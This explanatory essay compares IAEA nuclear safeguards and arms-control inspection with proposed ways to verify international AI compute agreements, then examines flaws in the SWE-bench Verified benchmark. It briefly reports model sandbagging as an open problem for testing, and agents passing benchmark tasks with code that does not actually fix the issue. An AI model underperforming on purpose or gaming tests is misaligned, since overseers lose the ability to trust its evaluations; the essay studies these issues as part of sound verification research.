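Here the formula gives 100 × (1 − 0.1<sup>1/5</sup>) = 36.9, so the inspector measures 37 cans. The exact detection probability, found by counting all the possible samples, is 90.7%, so the approximation is good. By the same formula, the inspector of the 20 market stalls would have to test 14 scales instead of five for a 90% chance of finding at least one of the two rigged ones.

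The IAEA also uses detection probabilities of 50% and 20%, which require samples of 13 and five cans. Even at 20%, if the cans stay empty and the inspector draws a new sample every month, the chance of catching the state within a year is 93%, though the state might finish its bomb before it is caught.

The calculation assumes that the inspector recognises every empty can she measures. If her instrument misses one empty can in five, the detection probability falls from about 91% to 83%. As with the market scales, the sample must also be unpredictable, and it must be impossible to swap or refill the cans afterwards.

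The state could also obtain 8 kg by taking 80 g from each of the 100 cans. Every sampled can would then be short, but the inspector would need an instrument precise enough to detect the missing 5%. The agency therefore divides its samples between quick instruments that detect empty containers and more precise ones that detect small shortages.

Finally, the formula holds only if there really are 100 cans. The inspector got that number from the state, and a can that isn't on the state's list has no chance of being sampled.

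### What inspectors found in Iraq in 1991

Iraq had been a party to the NPT since 1969. Twice a year, inspectors visited its declared facilities at the Tuwaitha research centre, which were mainly two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) says these occupied little more than a quarter of the site. After the Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to declare everything and gave the IAEA much greater powers to look for it. Leslie Thorne led one of the special inspections that followed.

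Iraq first denied having any material usable in weapons. Its second declaration, on 27 April 1991, listed 23 buildings at Tuwaitha, but the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) notes that it left out the secret plants for enriching uranium. In May the first inspection team visited one of these plants, Tarmiya, where Iraq claimed to make transformers. The inspectors noticed a huge electricity supply and rows of identical distribution cabinets, which didn't fit that claim.

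Soon after they left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. Veterans of the American wartime bomb project studied pictures of the buildings at Tarmiya, and the evidence suggested calutrons, which use magnets to separate uranium isotopes. The discs were the calutrons' magnets. In June, Iraqi guards kept the second team out of the camp that held them. When the team got in three days later, the equipment was gone. The inspectors then arrived unannounced at another camp. While guards argued with them at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Two colleagues chased it by car and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with equipment.

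In July, Iraq admitted to three enrichment programmes and to nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. The uranium amounted to nearly 40 significant quantities by the agency's measure. In September, inspectors found a progress report on the design of a bomb. When the inspectors refused to give up the documents, Iraqi authorities held them in a Baghdad car park for days.

The accounts of declared material had been roughly right. The first team quickly located most of it, including irradiated fuel that Iraqis had buried in farmland during the bombing. Accounting could not reveal the secret programme because the programme's uranium had never entered the accounts. The IAEA's booklet of the early 1980s had described Iraq as abiding by its safeguards obligations. This may have been true then, but regular inspections would have given much the same impression for years after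 Iraq stopped complying.

Iraq was still some way from success. It said its calutrons had produced about 1.3 kg of slightly enriched uranium, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq’s Nuclear Weapon Program Profile*. That uranium contained less than 70 g of uranium-235.

Iraq also had a quicker plan to use declared material. After invading Kuwait in 1990, it started a crash programme to make one or two bombs from its safeguarded highly enriched uranium, according to The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* (1998). The agency estimates that converting such material into bomb parts takes one to three weeks if the fuel is fresh and one to three months if it is irradiated. Because inspectors visited only twice a year, a state that had everything else ready could have made the parts between visits. Inspectors would have found the theft when they checked the accounts, but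 perhaps too late.

### From correct declarations to complete ones

The IAEA had always had the right to apply safeguards to all of Iraq's nuclear material, declared or not. But inspectors used to check whether a state's first report was correct while tacitly assuming it was complete, according to Richard Hooper, who managed the reforms after 1991 (*The changing nature of safeguards*, IAEA, 2003). The inspectors had few ways to find out whether anything was missing.

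The Additional Protocol, which the agency's board approved in 1997, gave inspectors more information and access. Each state decides whether to sign it. A state that accepts it declares more of its nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, as well as related research and the manufacture of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site at short notice and can collect environmental samples outside declared locations.

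The agency also began to evaluate each state as a whole, rather than only its individual plants. Analysts compare the state's declarations with trade records, scientific papers, satellite images and information from other governments. For example, they can check whether a state has imported more uranium than its declared reactors could use. If they find an inconsistency, they ask the state to explain it.

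The two kinds of conclusion give different answers to the five questions:

| | Declared material | The whole state |
|---|---|---|
| What is claimed? | The state has not diverted this material | All the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful activities |
| Of which object? | The items and plants on the state's list | The entire country, including places nobody has listed |
| On what assumptions? | The samples are unpredictable and the instruments work | Secret work leaves traces that analysts can find and recognise |
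| Against what adversary? | A state that takes from its declared stock | A state that builds a second programme out of sight |
| With what chance of error? | Chosen in advance for sampling; no overall figure for seals, cameras and accounts together | No known figure |

The second claim is closer to what other governments want to know, but no formula gives the probability that it is wrong, because inspectors can't randomly sample sites they don't know about. The IAEA draws this "broader conclusion" when a state has the protocol in force and a thorough evaluation finds no sign of diversion or undeclared work. The agency says it can't give absolute assurance.

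The agency's published conclusions therefore need careful reading. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that, for 2024, the IAEA concluded that the items under safeguards in India, Israel and Pakistan had remained in peaceful activities. India and Pakistan have tested nuclear weapons, and Israel is widely believed to have them. The conclusion can still be accurate, because none of the three belongs to the NPT and their agreements cover only particular items. It does not mean that the IAEA has verified that all nuclear activity in these countries is peaceful.

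Checking completeness also depends heavily on the state's cooperation. Hooper contrasts South Africa, whose authorities helped inspectors through a long and successful review of its nuclear history, with North Korea, which stopped cooperating as problems surfaced.

### "Trust, but verify"

President Ronald Reagan was fond of the Russian proverb "trust, but verify", and repeated it in December 1987 when he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. It was the first treaty to let the two countries' inspectors onto each other's soil, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2007).

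A week later, Reagan's arms control adviser Paul Nitze said in a speech that the administration wanted "effective" verification, which meant detecting any militarily significant violation in time to respond. (The CIA file *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988) includes the speech.) Inspectors would count the missiles, watch their destruction, revisit the old bases at short notice and monitor a plant that had assembled them.

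Nitze admitted that the Soviet Union might still hide a missile. Only inspections at any time and in any place, with no right of refusal, could offer hope of ruling that out, and the United States didn't want to give Soviet inspectors such rights on American territory. But he argued that a few hidden missiles would be of little use. The Soviet Union couldn't test them, train troops to fire them or maintain their bases without being noticed, and an army can't rely for long on missiles it never tests.

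Some senators were not reassured. Belcher (1988), in *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, reported that Jesse Helms cited a classified estimate that the Soviet Union might have up to 300 more missiles than the 650 it had declared. Nitze replied that the declared figures were generally within the range of intelligence estimates. The dispute was again over whether a state's declaration was complete, three years before the discoveries in Iraq.

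Other critics disputed that small violations are harmless. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argued that Soviet violations of earlier agreements had often been militarily significant and that the existing arrangements had not deterred them. This is a reasonable objection to any standard with a threshold, because somebody has to decide what counts as significant, and a government that wants to keep a treaty may be tempted to set the threshold high. But demanding certainty would have ruled out the INF Treaty, under which the two countries finished destroying their declared missiles by June 1991.

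Nuclear safeguards have a similar standard, with a significant quantity as the threshold and the timeliness goal as the deadline. The thresholds are very different because one bomb could transform the position of a state that has none, while a few unreliable missiles would have made little difference to the Soviet Union.

A complete ban also made the inspectors' work easier. Under the INF Treaty, a single missile found after the deadline was a violation. Nitze said that the next treaty, on long-range missiles, would need more intrusive checks because it would limit their numbers rather than ban them. Inspectors who found a long-range missile would still have to establish whether the country had exceeded its limit.

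### Treaties without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectorate and no system of accounts. A member that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the Security Council, where five countries have a veto.

The Soviet Union was one of the five, and it secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme after joining the convention. In 1979, anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the laboratory but had no right to visit it, and the dispute lasted until Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged a military cause in 1992. Negotiators later spent six years drafting a system of declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing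 that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets.

Inspectors might not have caught the Soviet programme. A laboratory can grow a large stock of bacteria from one vial, so biology has no equivalent of 8 kg of plutonium to track, and vaccine makers use much of the same equipment as weapon makers. But inspectors would have had a right to ask questions at Sverdlovsk and a declaration to compare with the answers. Iraq's false declarations helped inspectors in this way. Its false claim about a transformer factory, for example, gave them something to disprove.

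The INF Treaty is a closer comparison because its inspections stopped in May 2001, ten years after the last missiles were destroyed. The Foreign Service Journal (2020) argues that ending them left the treaty vulnerable. The United States noticed signs of a Russian violation after 2010, publicly accused Russia in 2014, and withdrew in 2019. Russia denied the violation. Inspectors at the old missile sites might have missed a new missile developed elsewhere, so ending inspections may have made little difference. The United States detected the violation without them, but it took years to respond and never got Russia to comply.

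### Deterrence and the decision about compliance

Inspections also work by deterrence, even when they are well short of perfect, as UNIDIR and VERTIC noted. This differs from a proof of a program's correctness, which is useful even if nobody knows about it. Suppose a state would gain *G* from undetected cheating and lose *L* if caught, and the probability of detection is *p*. Cheating is worthwhile on average if (1 − *p*) × *G* is greater than *p* × *L*. The gain must therefore be more than nine times the loss if the probability of detection is 90%, but only more than a quarter of the loss if it is 20%.

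This is why treaty inspectors can accept a known rate of misses that would be intolerable in a proof checker. But the state acts on its own estimates of *p*, *G* and *L*, and the agency only partly controls *p*. In its booklet, the IAEA acknowledged that detection might not be a meaningful risk for a state that expected no effective sanctions, and that governments are very reluctant to specify sanctions in advance. Iraq's leaders were about to fight a war anyway, so they probably had little more to fear from a critical report.

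It is also hard to measure how well deterrence works, since a government that decided against cheating is unlikely to announce it. Roberts finds little evidence that the agency has prevented a diversion in time. That counts against its record of detection, but is much weaker evidence about how many governments it has deterred.

Inspectors report discrepancies, but the agency's Board of Governors, made up of member states, decides whether a state has broken its agreement. If it has, the board reports the breach to the Security Council, which decides what to do. In 1993 the board found North Korea in breach after inspectors noticed discrepancies in its plutonium accounts. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The failure in this case was in the response, since inspectors had detected the problem more than a decade before the test.

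### Using the agency's methods for AI

People have often proposed an "IAEA for AI", and others have often rejected the idea because AI is so unlike uranium. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) sets that argument aside and looks for an AI equivalent of each of 24 tools that the agency uses to evaluate states. The tools draw on what states report, what inspectors collect, and other information such as news and scientific papers. Krawec attributes much of the system's success to comparing these sources.

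She considers the most feasible tool for AI to be a public database of news, research papers, company announcements and shipments of computing hardware. The IAEA has an internal database that gathers new items twice a day and ranks them by relevance. Analysts then confirm or discard each item. Independent researchers could build an AI version without anyone's permission. She rates voluntary reporting by AI developers as moderately feasible, since they already publish some documents about their models. She gives a low rating to compulsory inventories, which would count AI chips as if they were nuclear material, because they require an international body with the power to demand them.

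Krawec is probably right about the order, but the easiest tools are the least useful on their own. Analysts at the IAEA can use a news report because they can compare it with a declaration, and the agency can send inspectors to check. Users of a public database of AI news would have no compulsory declarations to compare it with. Voluntary reports would help, but developers could leave out anything they wanted to hide. The sampling formula also requires a list of items to sample from, so inspectors could not use it to check AI chips until somebody had compiled the inventory that Krawec considers hardest to get.

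## Proposed agreements on AI computing power and how they would be checked

Most proposals for international agreements on AI depend on counting chips, because chips are the only ingredient of a frontier model that inspectors could realistically count. AI chips are expensive physical objects, only a few companies can make them, and training a frontier model takes thousands of them for months. Anyone with access can copy the other main ingredients, data and algorithms, onto a small drive, along with the weights of the finished model. Inspectors could measure electricity, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that electricity has far more uses than AI chips do.

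A chip's use is harder to infer than plutonium's. If 8 kg of plutonium goes missing, inspectors know to worry about a nuclear weapon. A thousand chips could be training a forbidden model, answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather, so inspectors who had found every chip in a country would still have to work out what the chips were doing.

### From armed drones to training runs

In an early definition from 2021, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University used "AI verification" to mean determining whether a country's AI complies with the treaties that bind the country. This is compliance verification, as in arms control, applied to AI.

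CSET had military machines in mind. Inspectors would examine a drone, for example, to find out whether it contained any AI and whether that AI could fire the weapons. They would look only at certain "verification zones", such as the parts that control the use of force, so the owner could keep the rest secret. Afterwards they could check for tampering by comparing hashes of the software. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. They could also monitor the radiation that the electronics give off while the code runs. These methods are of limited use in a data centre, where inspectors already know there is AI and need to find out what it is being trained or used to do.

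In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in their memory. Developers would keep a record of each training run, detailed enough to show an inspector how the run produced those snapshots. Governments would also track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could secretly build up a large stock.

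To check a record, the inspector re-runs a few randomly chosen segments of the training. For each segment, the inspector starts from one set of saved weights, runs the declared code on the declared data, and should get roughly the next saved set. This takes far less compute than repeating the whole run. A developer might still be able to forge a record that passes, and Baker and colleagues say catching such forgeries requires further tests.

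A large violation is easier to find. Suppose a country has 100,000 chips and uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden run. Examining 230 chips at random gives a 90% chance of picking at least one of the 1,000, according to the formula that nuclear inspectors use for cans of plutonium. This assumes that the chips save accurate snapshots and that the list of 100,000 is complete.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) found the precedent of nuclear weapons fairly encouraging. It concluded that, with substantial preparation, the foreseeable problems of checking AI agreements would be no worse than those arms controllers had already managed. The preparation included private, secure and affordable ways to check chips, and an initial inspection system whose gaps governments could close quickly once they had the political will. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) examined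 ten ways to detect forbidden training runs and data centres, and possible ways to evade each. Some of these methods need little or no access to the suspected country, some need its permission, and some need rules about the chips themselves.

### Checks that could start now and checks that need years

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, deliberately adopts assumptions that make verification hard. It assumes that developers can spread the training of a large model over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms will rapidly increase what a given number of chips can do. It also assumes that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, which a treaty may have to cover too.

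Even so, they thought that some agreements are verifiable today, such as one to pool resources for a shared project, and that rules about what data centres compute could become verifiable after five years of serious effort. One scheme would require special monitoring hardware in data centres, plus a separate data centre that both sides had checked and could use to analyse secret material. Rules on AI-enabled weapons would be only slightly verifiable even after those five years, mainly because no army wants foreign inspectors examining its weapons in detail.

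Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, were more optimistic about an early start. They wrote the report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for warning that advanced AI could cause human extinction. They agreed that the great majority of the methods need years of research, but thought governments could often make up for missing technology by granting more access.

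The low-tech way to locate chips is to send people to count them and install cameras to make sure they stay put. The high-tech way is to have each chip answer signals from servers around the world. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it can't be more than 1,500 km away, because no signal travels faster than light. But each chip identifies itself with a secret key, and someone who extracted the key could put it in a device near Singapore and move the chip anywhere. Inspections could begin immediately if governments let the inspectors in, but the signal method probably needs more secure chips.

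Another option is to make large training runs impractical. When many chips train a model together, they have to exchange a lot of data about how to adjust the weights, whereas answering a user's question only requires sending some text. So inspectors could let 128 chips communicate freely with each other but allow very little data in and out of the group. The group could still serve customers, but it couldn't efficiently join thousands of other chips in training a large model. Inspectors would only have to check the cables and equipment, not the code.

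### The six layers

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the American research organisation RAND, wrote the most detailed of the three reports. They start from a state that has declared its large data centres and how it uses them. "Large" means thousands of high-end chips, and a large use means running that many for several months. To conclude that the state is complying, inspectors have to confirm four claims:

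1. The state really did the training and other work that it declared.
2. That work follows the rules.
3. The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. The state has no large undeclared data centres, or scattered collections of chips that add up to one.

A state that wants to cheat needs to get past only one of these checks, and will choose the weakest. If inspectors would catch a false declaration 95% of the time but a hidden data centre only 20% of the time, the overall chance of catching a cheating state is about 20%.

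Baker and colleagues call a set of methods that covers all four claims a "layer". Three of their layers are technical:

| Claim | Security features in the chips | Network taps | Physical sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared work really happened | Chips sign certificates of what they ran | Inspectors compare traffic with the declaration | Inspectors re-run random segments |
| Declared work follows the rules | Tests run on the state's own chips | Tests run on separate, trusted chips | Tests run on separate, trusted chips |
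| No other work in declared data centres | Certificates cover everything the chips do | No traffic is left unexplained | Power use and running times add up |
| No hidden data centres | Chips refuse to do forbidden work | Sealed servers refuse to do forbidden work | Inspectors track chips from factory to scrapyard |

The security features in the chips would give the most direct evidence. One of them, secure boot, lets a chip start only with approved system software, and that software could sign a certificate recording which code and data produced a model. Another, Confidential Computing, could let inspectors test a model without seeing its weights. But if chips block forbidden work, whoever sets the rules can also disable another country's computers, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

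Basic versions of these features already exist, and the British government's AI Security Institute has used some in a pilot with Anthropic. These versions are probably not secure enough to stop a hostile government. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Engineers often can't repair such flaws after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

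Network taps are devices that record a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers, without relying on the state's own chips. Traffic that doesn't fit the declared work would point to a false declaration or a secret second job. The taps are very intrusive because the traffic contains the developer's secrets. They also only work if the data is unencrypted or the state shares the key. Both sides would have to inspect the devices for hidden functions. Engineers could add simple taps to existing data centres, but recording everything that passes between individual chips would require redesigning the hardware around them.

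Physical sensors measure things like power use and temperature, which reveal much less about a developer's secrets. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and power meters show that the chips were busy throughout. If the declared jobs should have taken only 5 million chip-hours, the other 2.2 million would be enough to run about 1,000 chips for three months. The operator may have hidden a training run, or may just have run the declared jobs inefficiently. To tell the difference, inspectors need a good estimate of how fast each job should run, which is an unsolved problem. They also have to re-run parts of the declared work, so the developer's secrets must still enter a trusted computer. Keeping the margin of error small might require a sensor for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

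The three remaining layers depend on people. Whistleblower programmes would let employees see some of what their employer had declared, meet inspectors regularly in person, and perhaps earn a reward for reporting a violation. In interviews, employees might reveal a violation by accident, for example because their stories conflict. Intelligence agencies could spy on the other country. All three could expose any kind of violation, including a hidden data centre. Whistleblower programmes and interviews are much less intrusive than espionage because inspectors could limit what they ask employees.

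Baker and colleagues consider these three the closest to ready because governments have used all of them before. It is unclear how well they would work. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, inspectors would have a 94% chance of hearing about it. With 20 carefully chosen people, the chance would be 18%, and it could be much lower if their government was watching them closely. AI is also taking over more of the work, so future violations may need fewer accomplices.

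If each of the six layers independently missed half of all violations, together they would miss only 1.6%. Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", but a determined government could weaken several at once by controlling both the chip supply and the staff. Tampering with chips also takes people, though, and any of them might talk. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, but they expect that states will be able to get around the technical layers until the research progresses substantially.

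### Recording the traffic and recomputing a sample

In 2026 engineers were working on systems that combine network taps with re-running. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Naci Cankaya of MIRI, sets out a detailed design and invites experts to find mistakes. The design assumes that each side is a government working with all its companies, that the inspected government wants to break the agreement secretly, and that the inspecting government wants to steal the other's models.

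The system would work as follows:

1. Taps on the cables into and out of each group of AI servers compute hashes of all the traffic.
2. Only the hashes leave the building. They don't reveal the traffic, which the inspected country stores or keeps the means to reproduce exactly.
3. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the country must put the matching traffic into a sealed computing facility on its own site.
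4. Computers in the facility hash the traffic again to make sure that nobody has changed it. They then repeat the declared computation and compare the results.
5. The computers screen the work for violations and release a short verdict.

The country has to commit to a version of events before it knows which parts the inspectors will examine. If it can't produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails the check. If the traffic matches but the computation gives a different result, either the declaration was false or there was a technical fault, and the two sides have to investigate. Cankaya acknowledges that a cosmic ray flipping one bit could look like cheating, and that an agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every fault as a violation.

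Each country puts its own computers in the sealed facility, so neither has to trust the other's chips, and a verdict leaves only if both countries' computers agree. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by slightly changing the chemistry of its silicon, which is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. The only parts that both countries must be able to inspect are simple ones such as optical splitters, in which two glass fibres touch so that the light splits between them. Cankaya would replace the sealed facility with zero-knowledge proofs if they become practical. These proofs confirm a claim without revealing the data behind it.

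The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot with network taps and recomputation on a rack of Nvidia chips. In Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace*, the firm gives three examples of claims that such technology could check:

- The chips are only running finished models, not training new ones. If repeating users' requests on a finished model reproduces the recorded output, that part of the traffic has an innocent explanation.
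- The model in use is a particular one that has passed certain tests. Inspectors can repeat the requests with that model's weights and see whether the answers match.
- A training run is using the agreed code and data. Inspectors can re-run parts of it, as in Shavit's scheme.

Checking what people use an approved model for is much harder, and Cankaya describes forbidden use as the most difficult violation to detect. Suppose one job in 100,000 is forbidden, such as helping someone design a weapon, and inspectors check a million jobs at random. If their software recognises every forbidden job in the sample, the chance of missing them all is about 1 in 22,000. If it recognises only one in a hundred, that chance rises to about 90%. Recomputation proves that a certain model gave a certain answer, but a person or a program must still judge whether the answer was part of a forbidden project. Inspectors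 can recheck old records when better software becomes available, so a cheat has to worry about future methods as well as current ones.

The taps also miss some activity inside a group of servers. Traffic between the chips is much heavier than traffic in and out of the group, so it would be more expensive to tap. A secret computation could stay inside the group and produce no suspicious traffic at the taps until somebody tried to take out the results. Cankaya therefore adds other checks, such as surprise demands for the contents of a chip's memory. Taps also can't detect computations in buildings where nobody has installed them.

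Cankaya wants evasion to be either very likely to be caught or too small to matter, much like Nitze's standard for the INF Treaty. The draft leaves readers to decide how much secret computing would matter. Cankaya also wants the system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors and to take weeks or months to install. Nobody has yet shown that it can meet these targets or withstand a hostile government. Amodo reports that another company, Lucid Computing, is running a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat such methods and publishes the results, including the failures.

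### Hidden chips and falling compute needs

Many critics of compute limits worry about sites that inspectors don't know about. As in Iraq, a state could follow the rules at its declared sites while running the real programme somewhere else. Satellites can spot a large data centre, but a state could build one underground or underwater, or spread the chips over many small sites. Baker and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart, therefore prefer to track the chips themselves, starting at the few factories that make them.

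Tracking works best for new chips. Inspectors would have to reconstruct where chips already sold had gone. One study estimated that Nvidia alone shipped nearly four million data centre chips in 2023. If inspectors accounted for 99% of four million chips, the remaining 40,000 would still be enough for several of the large training runs that Baker and colleagues want to detect.

The compute needed to reach a given level of ability also keeps falling as algorithms improve. Suppose a treaty bans training runs that use 10,000 chips for three months, because such a run could produce a dangerous model. If the compute needed for that model halves every year, 625 chips would be enough after four years, even if the chips hadn't improved. Governments could lower the limit each year, but they would then have to inspect more and more small data centres and eventually ordinary businesses.

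Baker and colleagues accept this objection. They think limiting compute probably cannot prevent violations indefinitely. Inspections would instead let governments watch the most advanced models and prepare defences before the same abilities become cheap. Limits on making chips could buy more time, at a high cost. This is a reasonable case for a temporary measure, but it means an agreement on compute would become less effective every year unless governments used the time well.

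### "No run above the limit" and "no dangerous model"

Even a perfect inspection system could confirm only that nobody had broken the limit. A dangerous model might already have existed when the limit took effect. Somebody might train one below the limit with better algorithms, or give a permitted model a dangerous skill with a little further training. A spy could steal the weights of a legally trained model. The limit might also be too high. Conversely, a training run above the limit might produce a model that only forecasts the weather.

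Baker and colleagues write that verifying a rule such as "trained with fewer than X operations" leaves open whether the rule addresses the danger that policymakers are worried about. Engineers would call answering that question validation, and someone other than the inspectors has to do it. The paper's methods also don't necessarily cover small uses of frontier models, and Baker and colleagues say it isn't clear that a frontier model must run on a large scale to be dangerous.

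To learn whether a model is dangerous, people have to test it. Inspection technology can confirm that the tested model is the one in use and that nobody interfered with the results. But Scher and Thiergart point out that the science of such tests is at an early stage, so even an authentic test may not measure the right thing. Harack and colleagues list "sandbagging", in which a model performs below its real ability, among the open-ended problems. Nobody can test a model they don't know about, so showing that no dangerous model exists anywhere would take both a complete search and a reliable test, and none of these proposals offers both.

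### The 2026 debate about a slowdown

In June 2026, Anthropic called for global verification systems. On 28 July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems help to build their successors. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message.

Sceptics replied that the technology isn't ready, because governments would reject any monitoring that exposed their secrets, and the methods that protect secrets aren't yet robust. For example, the Chinese government might extract the secret keys from its chips or use lasers to flip bits in them. On this view, a slowdown would have to wait for years of research.

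AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments could do without the new technology if they gave up some secrecy. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies, question employees, and read internal messages, code and records of what the chips were doing. (Anthropic has let in outside evaluators, but not inspectors from a rival government.) The companies already keep most of these records for their own purposes. To find hidden projects, the two governments would compare chip makers' sales records with the chips in declared data centres, and also check satellite images and electricity data.

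The proposal is a good answer to the claim that nobody can start without new inventions. It could also cover rules that are hard to check with hardware, such as a ban on letting AI do research on its own. But a company that wanted to cheat could do the forbidden work outside the systems that keep these records. AI Frontiers also argues that spies can already steal most of the companies' secrets, so showing them to inspectors would add little risk. Governments may not agree, since they spend a lot of money trying to stop spies. Putting inspectors in known companies also does little about unknown ones, for which the proposal still depends on accurate chip counts.

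The two sides disagree mostly about how much secrecy governments would give up and how much cheating they would tolerate. Harack and colleagues rated rules on data centres as unverifiable today, but they wanted a method that protected even military secrets. AI Frontiers drops that requirement, so its approach can start earlier.

In September 2026, American and Chinese leaders were about to meet, and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had just made new commitments. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assesses those commitments. Wagman (2026) argued in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Salib (2026) argued in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently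 in second place, an obstacle that no inspection method can remove. In Salib's view, the United States must therefore be prepared to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal.

Researchers from the United States and China were still able to work together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. It concludes that the methods vary in maturity and that finding ones acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University also wants scientists from both countries to develop checks that don't expose model weights or trade secrets, but warns in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that it would be naive to expect verification to remove politics from technology.

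The governments agreed to much less than a slowdown. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that in late September they decided to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. In November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this will work. Checking it would mean finding out what AI can control inside a weapon. CSET tried to solve that problem in 2021, and Harack and colleagues expect it to remain extremely difficult.

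## SWE-bench Verified: testing under the name of verification

A limit on computing power doesn't show what a particular model can do, so somebody has to test the models. AI developers rely heavily on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a method of scoring. One of the best known is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024. "Verified" means that people had checked the tasks, not the models, though a company that announces a high score can easily give the impression that its model has been verified.

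The original SWE-bench appeared in 2023. Its tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Each task starts from an "issue", a user's report of a fault or a missing feature in one of 12 open-source Python projects. An AI agent gets the issue and the project's code and has to change the code to resolve the issue. A program then runs two groups of tests that the agent hasn't seen. The first group failed before the human programmers fixed the issue and passed afterwards. The second group passed both before and after, so a failure there means the agent has broken something else. The agent has to pass every test in both groups.

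The tests therefore serve as the specification, but the programmers wrote them to check their own fix, not every possible fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives the example of a user who noticed that a function ignored one of its settings. The test required the function to show a warning in the exact words the programmers had agreed on in a discussion the agent couldn't see, so an agent could deal with the issue sensibly and still fail.

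OpenAI worked with SWE-bench's creators and 93 software developers to remove such tasks. For each of 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, three of the developers independently rated, from 0 to 3, how unclear the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or higher on either scale. This eliminated 68.3% of the tasks and left about 540, from which OpenAI chose the final 500.

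GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, solved 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 16% of the original SWE-bench. The new set had fewer long tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the screening had probably removed many nearly impossible tasks.

SWE-bench's website calls the 500 tasks a "human-validated subset", which is a better description than "Verified" because the developers were doing validation, checking whether the tests served their purpose.

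### Tests that reject good code and tests that accept bad code

The screening was mainly designed to catch tests that reject correct code. Developers rated tests for this error, but they had no rating for tests that accept incorrect code, only a space for comments on other problems. This suited OpenAI, which was using the benchmark to watch for dangerous levels of autonomy and didn't want to underestimate its models. The screening is less useful to a company that wants to know whether an agent's code works.

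In one SWE-bench task, the test for a curve-fitting function covers only data in which both variables have missing values. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes an incorrect change that passed for this reason. It also cites earlier work in which agents could pass 5.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without resolving the underlying issues.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, searched harder for wrong solutions that had passed the original tests and found many more. They wrote tests for parts of the code that the original tests never reached. They also produced plausible but wrong solutions and added tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the 30 best agents' solutions that had passed the old ones. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2% (from 394 tasks to 311), and it dropped to fifth place. Stricter tests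 can also reject correct code, which is the fault that the screening was meant to remove, so the true scores may be somewhat higher.

The screening also missed many such faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests call a new function by a name that the issue never mentions. In another, the tests cover three separate issues, but the agent is given only one.

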